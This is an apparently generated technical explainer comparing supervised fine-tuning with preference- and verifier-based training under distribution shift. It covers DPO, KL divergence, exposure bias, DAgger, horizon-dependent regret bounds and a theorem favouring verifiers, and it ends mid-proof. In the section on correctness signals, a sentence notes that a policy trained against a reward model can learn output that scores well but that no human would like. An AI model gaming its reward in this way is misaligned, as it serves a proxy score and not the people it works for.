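# Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations versus preference-based learning under distribution shift

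## Learning from demonstrations, learning from judgements, and what can shift

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model given "What is the capital of France?" continues by asking for the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train the model further, using two broad kinds of material, demonstrations and judgements. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are good answers that somebody has written. Training on judgements uses verdicts on answers, such as "this one is better than that one" or "this one is correct", to make the successful answers more likely. Learning from human preferences is the best-known case.

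Both kinds of training tend to help on inputs that resemble the training data. The harder question is which works better under distribution shift, when the model is used in situations that differ from those in its training data.

Developers usually train on both demonstrations and preferences. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, started with about a million demonstrations, then used about a million preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on roughly ten thousand problems with checkable answers. According to Lambert, recipes in 2026 are more varied, but SFT still normally comes first. Developers therefore usually need to know how much to expect from each stage and what they lose by skipping one.

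### Copying an expert

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Because the model maps text to probabilities for the next token, it can be called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The input is the prompt. A trace is one complete response to the prompt, including any reasoning the model writes before the answer. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, so it may already have been through earlier rounds of fine-tuning.

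The expert is whatever supplies the demonstrations, which can be a person, a stronger model, or the base model itself with its wrong answers removed. In the last case, several traces are sampled from the base model and the correct ones are kept. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the predominant ways to build expert data.

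For a prompt x and an expert trace with tokens a₁, a₂, …, the SFT loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the policy π gives to the expert's tokens:

L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The formula is the one used for the original text prediction, except that tokens in the prompt do not count towards it.

Suppose the prompt is "What colour is the sky?" and the expert wrote "It is blue", three tokens. Suppose the policy currently gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "blue" only 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2, and most of it comes from the last word. An update raises the raw score of each expert token by an amount proportional to one minus its probability, so "blue" gets a much bigger push than "is". It lowers the score of each alternative in proportion to that alternative's current probability. If "grey" held 0.6 at the third position and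 "clear" 0.3, one step of size one on the scores would leave "blue" at about 0.31, "grey" at 0.41 and "clear" at 0.28. (A real update changes weights that the whole network shares, so it also alters what the model writes on other prompts.)

The probability of "Clear" went down even though it is a good answer. The loss has no information about which alternatives were wrong, so it lowers the probability of everything the expert did not write. The policy was also trained to predict the third word only after the expert's "It is". If it had started with "Usually", nothing in this example would have trained it on how to continue.

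Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the SFT update as a reinforcement learning update in which the policy generates its own answers and receives a reward only for an exact match with the expert's answer. The reward is one divided by the policy's probability of producing that answer. The sky answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, so its implicit reward is 25. An expert trace that the policy would produce once in a million attempts has an implicit reward of a million. The rarity and the reward cancel on average, but this form of the update shows how strongly SFT pulls the model towards text it would almost never produce.

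### Preferences, reward models and DPO

The usual argument for learning from preferences is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. But Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that preference data can be very noisy, that privacy may rule out showing the material to annotators, and that demonstrations are of higher quality.

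*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model writes pairs of answers to prompts, people choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score well under the reward model.

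To get from marks to scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap:

P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and its loss on a labelled pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change its predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. A high score means that a response is better than the other answers people saw, but it may still not be good. Sun also doubts that real preferences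 often satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption.

The reinforcement-learning step then looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward of the policy's own responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model after SFT, and KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update raises or lowers the probability of that response according to the score. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The RLHF objective therefore includes a term meant partly to limit distribution shift.

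Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form: it is π₀ with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled to sum to one. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels and the loss on a pair becomes

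L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Each update raises y⁺ relative to y⁻, and does so most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Only the gap enters here too. Lambert points out that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and that it is unclear where the lost probability goes.

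### Correctness is a different signal

Some answers can be checked without a subjective judgement of quality. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where a judge has to weigh clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where a short program can look for 77 and return a reward of one or zero. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Anything that determines whether a response is correct is a verifier, including a trained model, which may make mistakes. Reinforcement learning can use a verifier's output in place of a reward model's score. So can best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one without training the policy.

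A preference label records that a judge liked one response more than another, while a correctness label records whether a single response is right, regardless of its tone, length or tact. A policy trained against a reward model can learn to produce text that scores well but that no human would like. An exact check on a number is hard to exploit in this way, although it will pass a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The two signals can overlap, since a developer can pair correct responses with incorrect ones and train a Bradley-Terry model on the pairs, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

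Much of the literature that people cite for "preferences beat demonstrations" is about correctness. The theorem of Setlur and colleagues, among the strongest theoretical results in the area, compares verifier-free methods, which use only expert traces, with verifier-based methods, which use correctness-based rewards on the base model's own traces. It does not involve human preferences. Most of the recent experiments also reward correct answers, so each result below is labelled with the training signal it used.

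### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence turns up in nearly every explanation of why the two approaches behave differently. For distributions p and q over possible responses,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The order of p and q matters because the average is over what p produces. With p as the target and q as the model, this is the forward KL. The reverse KL swaps them, so it averages over what the model produces.

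If experts asked for a date write "5 March" 49.9% of the time, "March 5" 49.9% of the time, and a garbled blend 0.2% of the time, the target distribution has two peaks. One imperfect model gives each of the three outputs a third of its probability. Another gives "5 March" 98% and the other two 1% each. The forward KL is 0.39 for the even model and 1.61 for the concentrated one, because it heavily penalises giving little probability to something experts write half the time. The reverse KL is 1.44 for the even model and 0.64 for the concentrated one, because it heavily penalises producing garbled dates a third of the time but barely penalises the near-absence of "March 5". Forward KL is therefore usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking (a mode is a peak). A model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both, so the contrast applies only to models that cannot match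 it or have not done so yet.

SFT minimises the forward KL from the expert to the policy, which differs from the SFT loss only by a constant. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the reweighted π₀ described above. The two methods therefore differ in their target distribution as well as in the direction of the KL. With a correctness reward, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so the target favours correct traces but keeps their proportions relative to each other exactly as they were in π₀. For example, if π₀ is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the target is right about 65% of the time.

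The effect of mode-seeking on a model's existing abilities depends on the model's starting distribution. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, simulated this with one-dimensional bell curves. An "old" peak represented prior knowledge and a "new" peak represented the task to learn, and they trained the model until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve sitting on the old peak, its overlap with that peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, so forward KL caused slightly less forgetting, as the name "mass-covering" would suggest. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL caused less forgetting. It moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one largely unchanged, while forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12.

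*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis, but also shows that if the SFT data include a share of old examples, the best-fitting model keeps the old peak at exactly that share. Part of the apparent defect of forward KL is therefore due to the lack of old examples in the data. Chen and colleagues think the two-peaked start is the closer match to a real language model, which is plausible, but two curves on a line are far simpler than a language model.

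### Who writes the training text

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as a person, another model or a much earlier version of the same model. This distinction is separate from the one between demonstrations and judgements.

| Method | Signal | Source of the traces |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on outside demonstrations | Expert tokens | A person or another model: off-policy |
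| SFT on the base model's correct traces | Expert tokens, after a correctness filter | The base model: on-policy at first, then increasingly out of date |
| DPO on a stored dataset | Preferences | Usually other or earlier models: off-policy |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Predicted preferences | The policy as it trains: on-policy |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Correctness | The policy as it trains: on-policy |

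An experiment that compares SFT on outside demonstrations with reinforcement learning using a verifier changes both the training signal and the source of the text, so either could explain a better result for reinforcement learning. DPO also complicates the comparison because it is preference-based but usually off-policy. When the model that had generated the preference pairs was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred responses so that the reference policy would at least resemble that model.

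### Three things that can shift

"Distribution shift" covers at least three situations, and a method can do well in one and badly in another.

During SFT, the model always predicts the next token after text the expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text, which can differ from the expert's. One unusual word puts it in a context that no demonstration covers, even when the prompt came from the training set. Lambert uses the established name for this problem, exposure bias. Training on text the model itself generates addresses the problem directly, and the training signal need not be a reward. In on-policy distillation, for example, a student model writes the text and a teacher model grades each token.

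The prompts in use can differ from those in training, which is what most people mean by distribution shift. For example, a model that learned to summarise forum posts may then have to summarise news. On-policy data do not automatically protect against this shift, because they contain the policy's own answers to the old prompts. The judge may also be less reliable on news if it is a reward model trained only to compare summaries of forum posts. Setlur and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because its training and test problems come from the same distribution.

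The demonstrations can also differ from what the base model would write, and this mismatch is already present when training starts. A base model that solves algebra problems in four terse lines may receive demonstrations that run to three pages in another notation. To copy them, it has to change a great deal, perhaps including behaviour unrelated to algebra. Setlur and colleagues assume that a sensible expert stays fairly close to the base model, since imitating a distant one risks memorisation and unstable training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the fine-tuned model forgets of its old tasks. On-policy methods reached the same accuracy on the new task with less divergence.

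### Two ways a base model can vary

Several arguments depend on how varied the base model is, but "varied" can mean two things. A model can produce many different solutions to one prompt. Given the same algebra question ten times, it might factorise, complete the square, or guess and check, with solutions that vary in length and success. A model can also behave differently on different kinds of prompt, such as being excellent at algebra and hopeless at geometry, while answering any given question in much the same way each time.

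Two models can both average 50% on a test that is half algebra and half geometry, even if one solves every problem on half its attempts and the other always solves the algebra problems but never the geometry ones. A verifier is very useful for the first model because each prompt yields some correct traces to reinforce and some incorrect ones to discourage. For the second model, the verifier returns zero on every geometry trace, so reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at one prompt has no difference in reward to learn from. Geometry demonstrations would at least contain correct solutions, which this model never produces.

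Setlur and colleagues call a base model heterogeneous when its responses to the same prompt vary in reward. Their formal measure calculates how much the choice of next token changes the expected reward within each prompt, then averages over prompts. A model that gave one fixed answer to each question would therefore score zero, even if its abilities varied widely between questions.

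## Copying an expert over many steps: do small errors add up?

The oldest formal argument against imitation is that small errors multiply over a long task because a model trained only on the expert's text has to continue its own text, a problem called exposure bias. Ross and Bagnell (2010) made this argument in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* for game-playing programs, whose actions affect their later inputs. A language model's output also affects its later inputs. The number of steps in a task is its horizon, H, which for a language model is the length of the trace in tokens.

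Suppose every step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. In a run of H steps the expected number of disagreements is Hε, so the chance of at least one is no more than Hε. After a disagreement, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. Its training puts no limit on how badly it behaves there, so at worst it pays the full cost on every step, H in total. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

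J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

where J is the expected total cost. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be only Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 0.1, while the quadratic bound is 10.

An example from Ross and Bagnell reaches the quadratic cost. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the learner's cost in that example as (1 − εH)·J(expert) + H²ε. A single irreversible choice is enough to produce this formula. For example, a driver on a run of H = 100 steps must turn left at the first step, because turning right puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, at a cost of 1 per step. A learner that turns right 10% of the time and otherwise copies the expert perfectly has an error rate ε of only 0.001, because the first-step error is averaged over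 all 100 steps. It still spends one run in ten in the ditch, so its average extra cost is 10.

Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. Their formula fits a learner that should repeat the previous symbol but writes the opposite one with probability ε. After one slip, every later symbol is wrong until a second slip reverses the first. With ε at 0.001, a sequence of 100 symbols contains 4.7 wrong ones on average, and a sequence of 1,000 contains 284. If the learner were given the correct previous symbol at every step, as in SFT training, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

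### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner take over from the expert gradually, across several rounds of training. The 2011 paper replaced this with a simpler procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions. This is ordinary behaviour cloning.
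2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert goes through the situations the learner reached and labels each one with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new labels join the old data, and a fresh policy trains on all of it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert also takes control for a random share of the steps in early rounds, because a poor early policy reaches situations that a better one never will.

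DAgger's training signal is still the expert's action rather than a score, so its successes are evidence for using on-policy data, not for using judgements. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A human demonstrated with a joystick. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image into a steering command five times a second, and each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images. Training on more of the human's laps brought no improvement. Ross and colleagues' explanation is that these laps were nearly all alike, so the learner did not learn from them how to recover from its mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five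 rounds and never fell after fifteen. With a version of the earlier gradual method, it still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario pressed up against one. The imitating controller often got stuck in that position. The iterative methods eventually learned to get free because their data came to include such situations. DAgger's best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

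The benefit was much smaller in a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of characters right. A classifier that also used the previous letter, trained only with correct previous letters, got 83.6%, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The previous letter was the only part of the input that came from the learner's own output. A language model's own output can fill thousands of tokens of its input, so the small gain here does not show that exposure bias is minor in long answers.

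How much DAgger can help depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. The recoverability constant u is the largest increase in total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, some DAgger policy has an extra cost over H steps of at most about uHε plus a constant. The error rate ε is measured on the situations that arise during DAgger's training rounds, not just those the expert encounters.

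If an expert driver needs three steps to get back to the middle of the road, u is about 3. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the part of the bound that grows with length is 0.3. In the ditch example, even the expert cannot get out, so u is 100 and the bound is back to 10. A sign error halfway through a derivation is recoverable if a competent mathematician, given the page, would notice and fix it, but a wrong answer is not recoverable once it has been submitted.

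DAgger is also demanding for the expert, who has to be available throughout training to label the situations the learner gets into. Someone who records demonstrations can finish before training starts, but with DAgger they would have to keep correcting a model's half-written answers, possibly thousands of them. Robotics researchers still use the method. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant, HG-DAgger, to test one explanation of why robots may do better when they carry out many actions per decision, which is that this limits compounding errors.

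### Counting whole traces instead of single steps

For more than a decade, the common view was that when a model learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, its error grows quadratically with the number of steps, and that interactive methods such as DAgger avoid this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the gap between the two approaches is smaller than it looked. They kept plain behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the SFT loss, but analysed the error over whole traces.

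Learners with the same per-step error rate ε can differ greatly in how much they lose. Suppose two learners both have an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. One makes a single mistake in 10% of runs. The other makes a mistake at every step in 0.1% of runs and copies the expert perfectly in the rest. If any departure from the expert can ruin a run, for a loss of 100, the first learner loses up to 10 on average and the second at most 0.1. The bound on average loss therefore depends on p, the share of runs with at least one departure. Ross and Bagnell's argument bounds p by Hε, which contributes one of the two factors of H.

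The SFT log loss is directly related to p. It adds up log-probabilities along a trace, so the policy that minimises it gives the complete demonstrations the highest probability. Foster, Block and Misra's general proof uses a statistical distance between distributions over whole traces. For a deterministic expert, which always does the same thing in the same situation, a short counting argument gives the same scaling.

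Let Π be the policy class, meaning the set of policies that training could produce, and let |Π| be their number. Suppose the expert is one of them. The expert gives each of the n demonstrations a probability of 1 (counting only the actions, and not chance events in the environment). The policy with the lowest loss must do at least as well, so it also gives every demonstration a probability of 1. Now take a bad policy that would depart from the expert in a share p of runs. On average it gives a whole expert run a probability of 1 − p, so its chance of a perfect score on all n demonstrations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−pn). The chance that any of the |Π| policies is this bad and still gets a perfect score is at most |Π|·e^(−pn). Setting that equal to a small failure probability δ gives

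p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

When the learner never departs from the expert, it earns what the expert would have earned. When it does depart, it loses at most R, the largest total reward available in a run. Its regret, the shortfall from the expert's expected reward, is therefore at most

R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

and the horizon appears nowhere. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 1% chance of failure, p is at most 0.0018, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

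Length can still affect the regret bound through R. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on length. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with length, as the guarantee for DAgger does. Foster, Block and Misra also prove that interactive methods cannot in general improve on this without further assumptions about the policy class, even in benign environments.

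The ditch example is consistent with all this. Ross and Bagnell's bound is correct for a learner that turns right 10% of the time. But every demonstration includes the first step, so a thousand demonstrations contain a thousand left turns. A policy with a 10% chance of turning right gives that data a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so SFT would replace it with any policy that reliably turned left. The bound takes the learner's error rate as given, while the newer analysis derives it from the number of demonstrations. For a deterministic expert inside the policy class, that error rate is lower than the old argument allowed for.

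### When the guarantee fails

The result depends on several assumptions, of which shared parameters across steps is the easiest to defend for language models. If a learner instead uses a separate rule for each of the H steps, chosen from M possibilities, there are Mᴴ policies and log|Π| is H·log M. With a reward at every step, the bound becomes H²·log M/n, which is again quadratic in H. A transformer (the network behind nearly all current language models) applies the same weights at every position, so a longer trace does not add parameters. Longer tasks may still need a richer set of policies, which would also make log|Π| grow with length.

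The formula also can't usefully predict the regret of a real model. A model with seven billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 78 billion. The bound on p would stay above 1, and so rule nothing out, until the developer had more than 78 billion demonstrations, far more than real models learn from. The result is useful for understanding how regret changes with length and the amount of data, but only when the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training. It therefore applies to exposure bias but doesn't cover new kinds of prompt.

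Foster, Block and Misra tested the scaling on simulated control tasks and Atari games, varying the horizon and the number of demonstrations. In the control environment they report, a simulated walking robot, regret did not depend on the horizon. In the Atari game, it fell slightly as the horizon grew. They also trained a small transformer on a language-generation task, continuing strings of brackets so that each one closes in the right order. They take the experiments together as support for the theory. Bracket matching is very different from writing prose. The control and Atari results are better evidence, because the old argument was about that kind of task.

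The assumption most likely to fail is that the expert belongs to the policy class, which is false whenever the expert knows or can do something the learner cannot. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that only partially observed their surroundings while the expert saw everything. Behaviour cloning got much worse as the horizon grew, even after the researchers adjusted for the error in predicting single actions. DAgger was less affected, probably because the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. The paper contrasts this with Foster, Block and Misra's experiments on similar tasks, where the learner could represent the expert and the horizon mattered little. It suggests that misspecification, meaning an expert outside the policy class, may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations.

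That reading also fits the older experiments. A human driver does not steer by a linear formula over pixel colours, and the Mario planner had access to the game's internal state, which the learner did not. Neither case meets the assumptions of the 2024 theorem, so the fact that extra demonstrations didn't help does not contradict it. Similar mismatches are common with language models. A person may look up a fact that is not in the prompt before writing a demonstration, and a small model may have to copy a much larger one.

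Log loss can make misspecification worse. Suppose only two policies are available, and neither matches the expert on traces of 100 tokens. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 90% of traces, but on the other 10% it gives one necessary token a probability of one in a million. Policy B gives every expert token a probability of 0.99. A's average loss per trace is 0.1 × 13.8, or 1.38, and B's is 100 × 0.01, or about 1.0. Log loss penalizes A's one very improbable token more than B's small chance of error on every token, so SFT selects B, even though A reproduces the whole trace 90% of the time and B only 37%.

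*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows in a general setting that when the expert lies outside the policy class, next-token prediction can return a policy whose error is larger than that of the best available policy by a factor proportional to H. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better. The paper leaves open whether access to the expert during training would remove this limitation. It also questions whether the standard additive definition of misspecification it uses is meaningful for language-model pre-training, so the factor of H shows what can happen rather than estimating the error of any actual model.

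Compounding is worse in robotics, where actions are continuous. Unlike a token, a steering angle can be slightly wrong, and an unstable system magnifies the deviation at each step. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps even when the learner meets a standard bound on its training error. At that rate, an error of 0.001 passes 1 after ten steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), no change to the learning procedure alone can rule this out, whereas compounding with discrete actions appears milder. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) explains that switching to the log loss does not work when a deterministic expert acts in a continuous space, because the learner would have to match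 an exact real number. Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so dramatic failures of cloned robots are weak evidence about SFT on text.

### Experts that do not always do the same thing

The guarantee so far is for a deterministic expert. Demonstrations for language models rarely come from one. Different annotators solve the same problem differently, and a model sampled at random gives a new trace each time. Foster, Block and Misra cover this case as well, and there the amount of variation decides how fast SFT learns. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, their bound on regret is

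√( σ² · log|Π| / n ) + R · log|Π| / n

The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's own choices affect the reward. At each step, compare the reward the expert can expect after the action just taken with the reward expected before choosing it. Square the difference, average over the expert's runs and add up the steps:

σ² = Σₕ E[ (Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ))² ]

Here V(sₕ) is the expected remaining reward in situation sₕ, and Q(sₕ, aₕ) is the same expectation once the expert has chosen action aₕ. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given situation, so Q equals V, σ² is zero, and only the R·log|Π|/n term is left. Variation that doesn't affect the reward also adds nothing to σ². For example, an expert who writes "It is blue" half the time and "The sky is blue" the other half has a σ² of zero if both answers earn the same reward. An expert who picks at random between a method that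 works and one that fails has a large σ².

This kind of variation can lower the learner's reward. For example, an expert at a fork in the road goes left about half the time. One road earns a point on each of the next 100 steps and the other earns nothing, but the demonstrations do not include rewards, so the learner cannot tell which road is better and can only match the expert's frequencies. After 10,000 demonstrations, its estimate of those frequencies is typically off by about half a percentage point. If it takes the better road that much less often than the expert does, it loses 0.5 points per run on average. If the expert always went the same way, one demonstration would be enough to copy the choice.

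More data helps only slowly, because the error in an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the error at the fork takes four times as many demonstrations, while halving the R·log|Π|/n term takes twice as many. Foster, Block and Misra prove a matching lower bound. For a given σ², there are tasks on which any method limited to n demonstrations, whatever its loss function, falls short of the expert by an amount of order √(σ²/n).

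This is also how quadratic dependence on the horizon returns. The total σ² cannot exceed R². If every step can earn a point, R is H, and regret can be as large as H·√(log|Π|/n). To bring regret below a fixed amount Δ, the developer then needs about H²·log|Π|/Δ² demonstrations, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number needed. With a deterministic expert, the developer needs H·log|Π|/Δ demonstrations, so doubling the length only doubles the number.

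The H² here describes how many demonstrations are needed, whereas Ross and Bagnell's H² describes the learner's loss. The mechanism also differs. In the fork example, the learner visits both roads in training and drives each perfectly, so it never ends up in an unfamiliar situation. A longer road only means that more reward depends on one poorly estimated choice. As a share of the total reward available, the worst-case regret is √(log|Π|/n), which doesn't depend on the horizon. The horizon also has no effect when an answer earns a single point for being correct, since R is then 1 however long the answer is. If mistakes are recoverable, meaning that no single choice changes the expected reward by more than u, then σ² is at most u²H, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with length.

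Long answers alone are therefore not a reason to expect SFT to fail, as long as the model can represent the expert. Failure is more to be expected when the expert's choices lead to very different rewards, and the developer can partly control this variation. Taking demonstrations from a single model that always writes its most probable token would make σ² zero, but the learner would see only one way of solving each problem. Filtering for correct answers removes the failures, but the remaining traces can still differ in other ways that affect the reward.

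DAgger would not help much at the fork, because the expert would only choose at random again. With a record of which road earned the points, the learner could identify the better road after a few runs and then outperform the expert by always taking it. Setlur and colleagues build on these results in their lower bound for language models, where a verifier provides the missing information.

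## A proof that copying correct traces can be worse than scoring them

At the fork in the road, the demonstrations recorded which road the expert took but not which road earned the points. Setlur and colleagues formalize this problem for language models. They compare a learner that copies correct solutions with one that receives scores, and prove that, under certain conditions on the base model, the advantage of scores grows with the length of the solutions and the amount of data.

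### A reward for finding the answer early

In the setting used by Setlur and colleagues, a model may write up to H tokens, its token budget. Each token receives a reward of 0 until the trace contains a correct solution. The token that completes the solution and every token after it receive 1, whatever the model writes next. With a budget of 100, a trace with a correct solution complete at token 21 scores 80, one with a correct solution complete at token 81 scores 20, and one that never contains a correct solution scores 0. Setlur and colleagues call this a bi-level reward and count a trace as correct if its score is above 0.

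The total therefore depends on speed as well as success. A quick guess uses few tokens but usually fails, while repeated attempts succeed more often but use up the budget. Developers don't necessarily train on this exact reward, but many penalise long answers or raise the token limit in stages, which has a similar effect. This reward matters for the theorem because it makes some correct traces worth much more than others.

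### What each learner sees

The verifier-free learner receives n unscored traces from an expert. The verifier-based learner receives n traces sampled from the base model, each with its total reward, and has no access to the expert.

How well copying works obviously depends on the expert. Setlur and colleagues measure how close it stays to the base model π_b with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π_e ‖ π_b) = E[ ( π_e(τ|x) / π_b(τ|x) − 1 )² ]

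The average is over prompts x and traces τ from the base model. An expert that doubles the probability of half the base model's traces and drops the other half is at a distance of 1. An expert that writes only the rarest 1% of the base model's traces, each 100 times as often as before, is at a distance of 99. The benchmark for both learners is the expert with the highest expected reward among those within a distance κ of the base model.

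The theorem also needs two properties of the base model. Heterogeneity is the σ² of the imitation bound. For text that sum over steps simplifies, because adding a token to the context involves no chance. It equals the variance of the total reward between traces for the same prompt, averaged over prompts:

σ² = E[ Var( r(τ) | x ) ]

Anti-concentration describes how often the base model does clearly better than its own average. For each prompt, c is the probability that a sampled trace satisfies

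r(τ) ≥ mean + σ√κ

where the mean, σ and κ are the values for that prompt. The base model is anti-concentrated if c stays above some fixed constant on every prompt. The threshold comes from a standard inequality: no policy within a distance κ of the base model can average more than the mean plus σ√κ. So c is the share of the base model's own samples that are at least as good as the best nearby expert is on average.

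A model can be somewhat heterogeneous and still have a tiny c. If it solves a problem immediately in one of every thousand attempts and fails in the rest, its standard deviation is about 3% of H, but c is 0.001.

### Early solutions and late ones

Suppose H is 100 and there is a single prompt. The base model is equally likely to solve it early, for 80 points, or late, for 20. Its mean score is 50, with a standard deviation of 30.

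Both habits lead to correct answers, so an expert that keeps every correct trace is identical to the base model. SFT on those traces teaches both habits equally, and the policy stays at about 50 points however many traces it trains on. A learner that receives scores will get both 80s and 20s within a few samples, and can then switch to producing only early solutions, which score 80 points.

Much of that 30-point gap comes from a poor choice of expert. The theorem makes a tougher comparison, against the best expert within a distance κ. In this example, that expert solves the problem early with probability (1 + √κ)/2.

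| Distance κ | Chance of an early solution | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 65 | 26 |
| 0.36 | 80% | 68 | 24 |
| 1 | 100% | 80 | 0 |

At κ = 1 the anti-concentration threshold is 50 + 30 = 80. Half the base model's samples reach it, so c is one half. But the expert at that distance always solves the problem early. Its reward doesn't vary, and every demonstration shows the same habit, which a learner can pick up from very few examples. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer scores to demonstrations from this expert. It applies to experts that are better than the base model but still mix good and bad habits.

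Setlur and colleagues expect most experts to be mixed, because experts have to stay near a varied base model. They prove that the variances of the expert and the base model differ by at most Hσ√(κ/2), with σ taken from the base model. In the example, the base model's variance is 900, so the bound guarantees that the expert has some variance only when κ is below 0.18. At κ = 1 the bound allows an expert with zero variance, and the table shows one.

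### Why copying costs H/√n

As at the fork, the learner has to estimate how often the expert makes each choice. With 400 demonstrations from the expert at κ = 0.36, the estimation error typically changes the learner's reward by about 1.2 points, which is the expert's standard deviation of 24 divided by √400.

The error might raise the learner's reward. If early solutions were known to be better, a learner could be designed to write more of them. The proof must rule this out, so it pairs each possible expert with a reward under which that expert is the better one.

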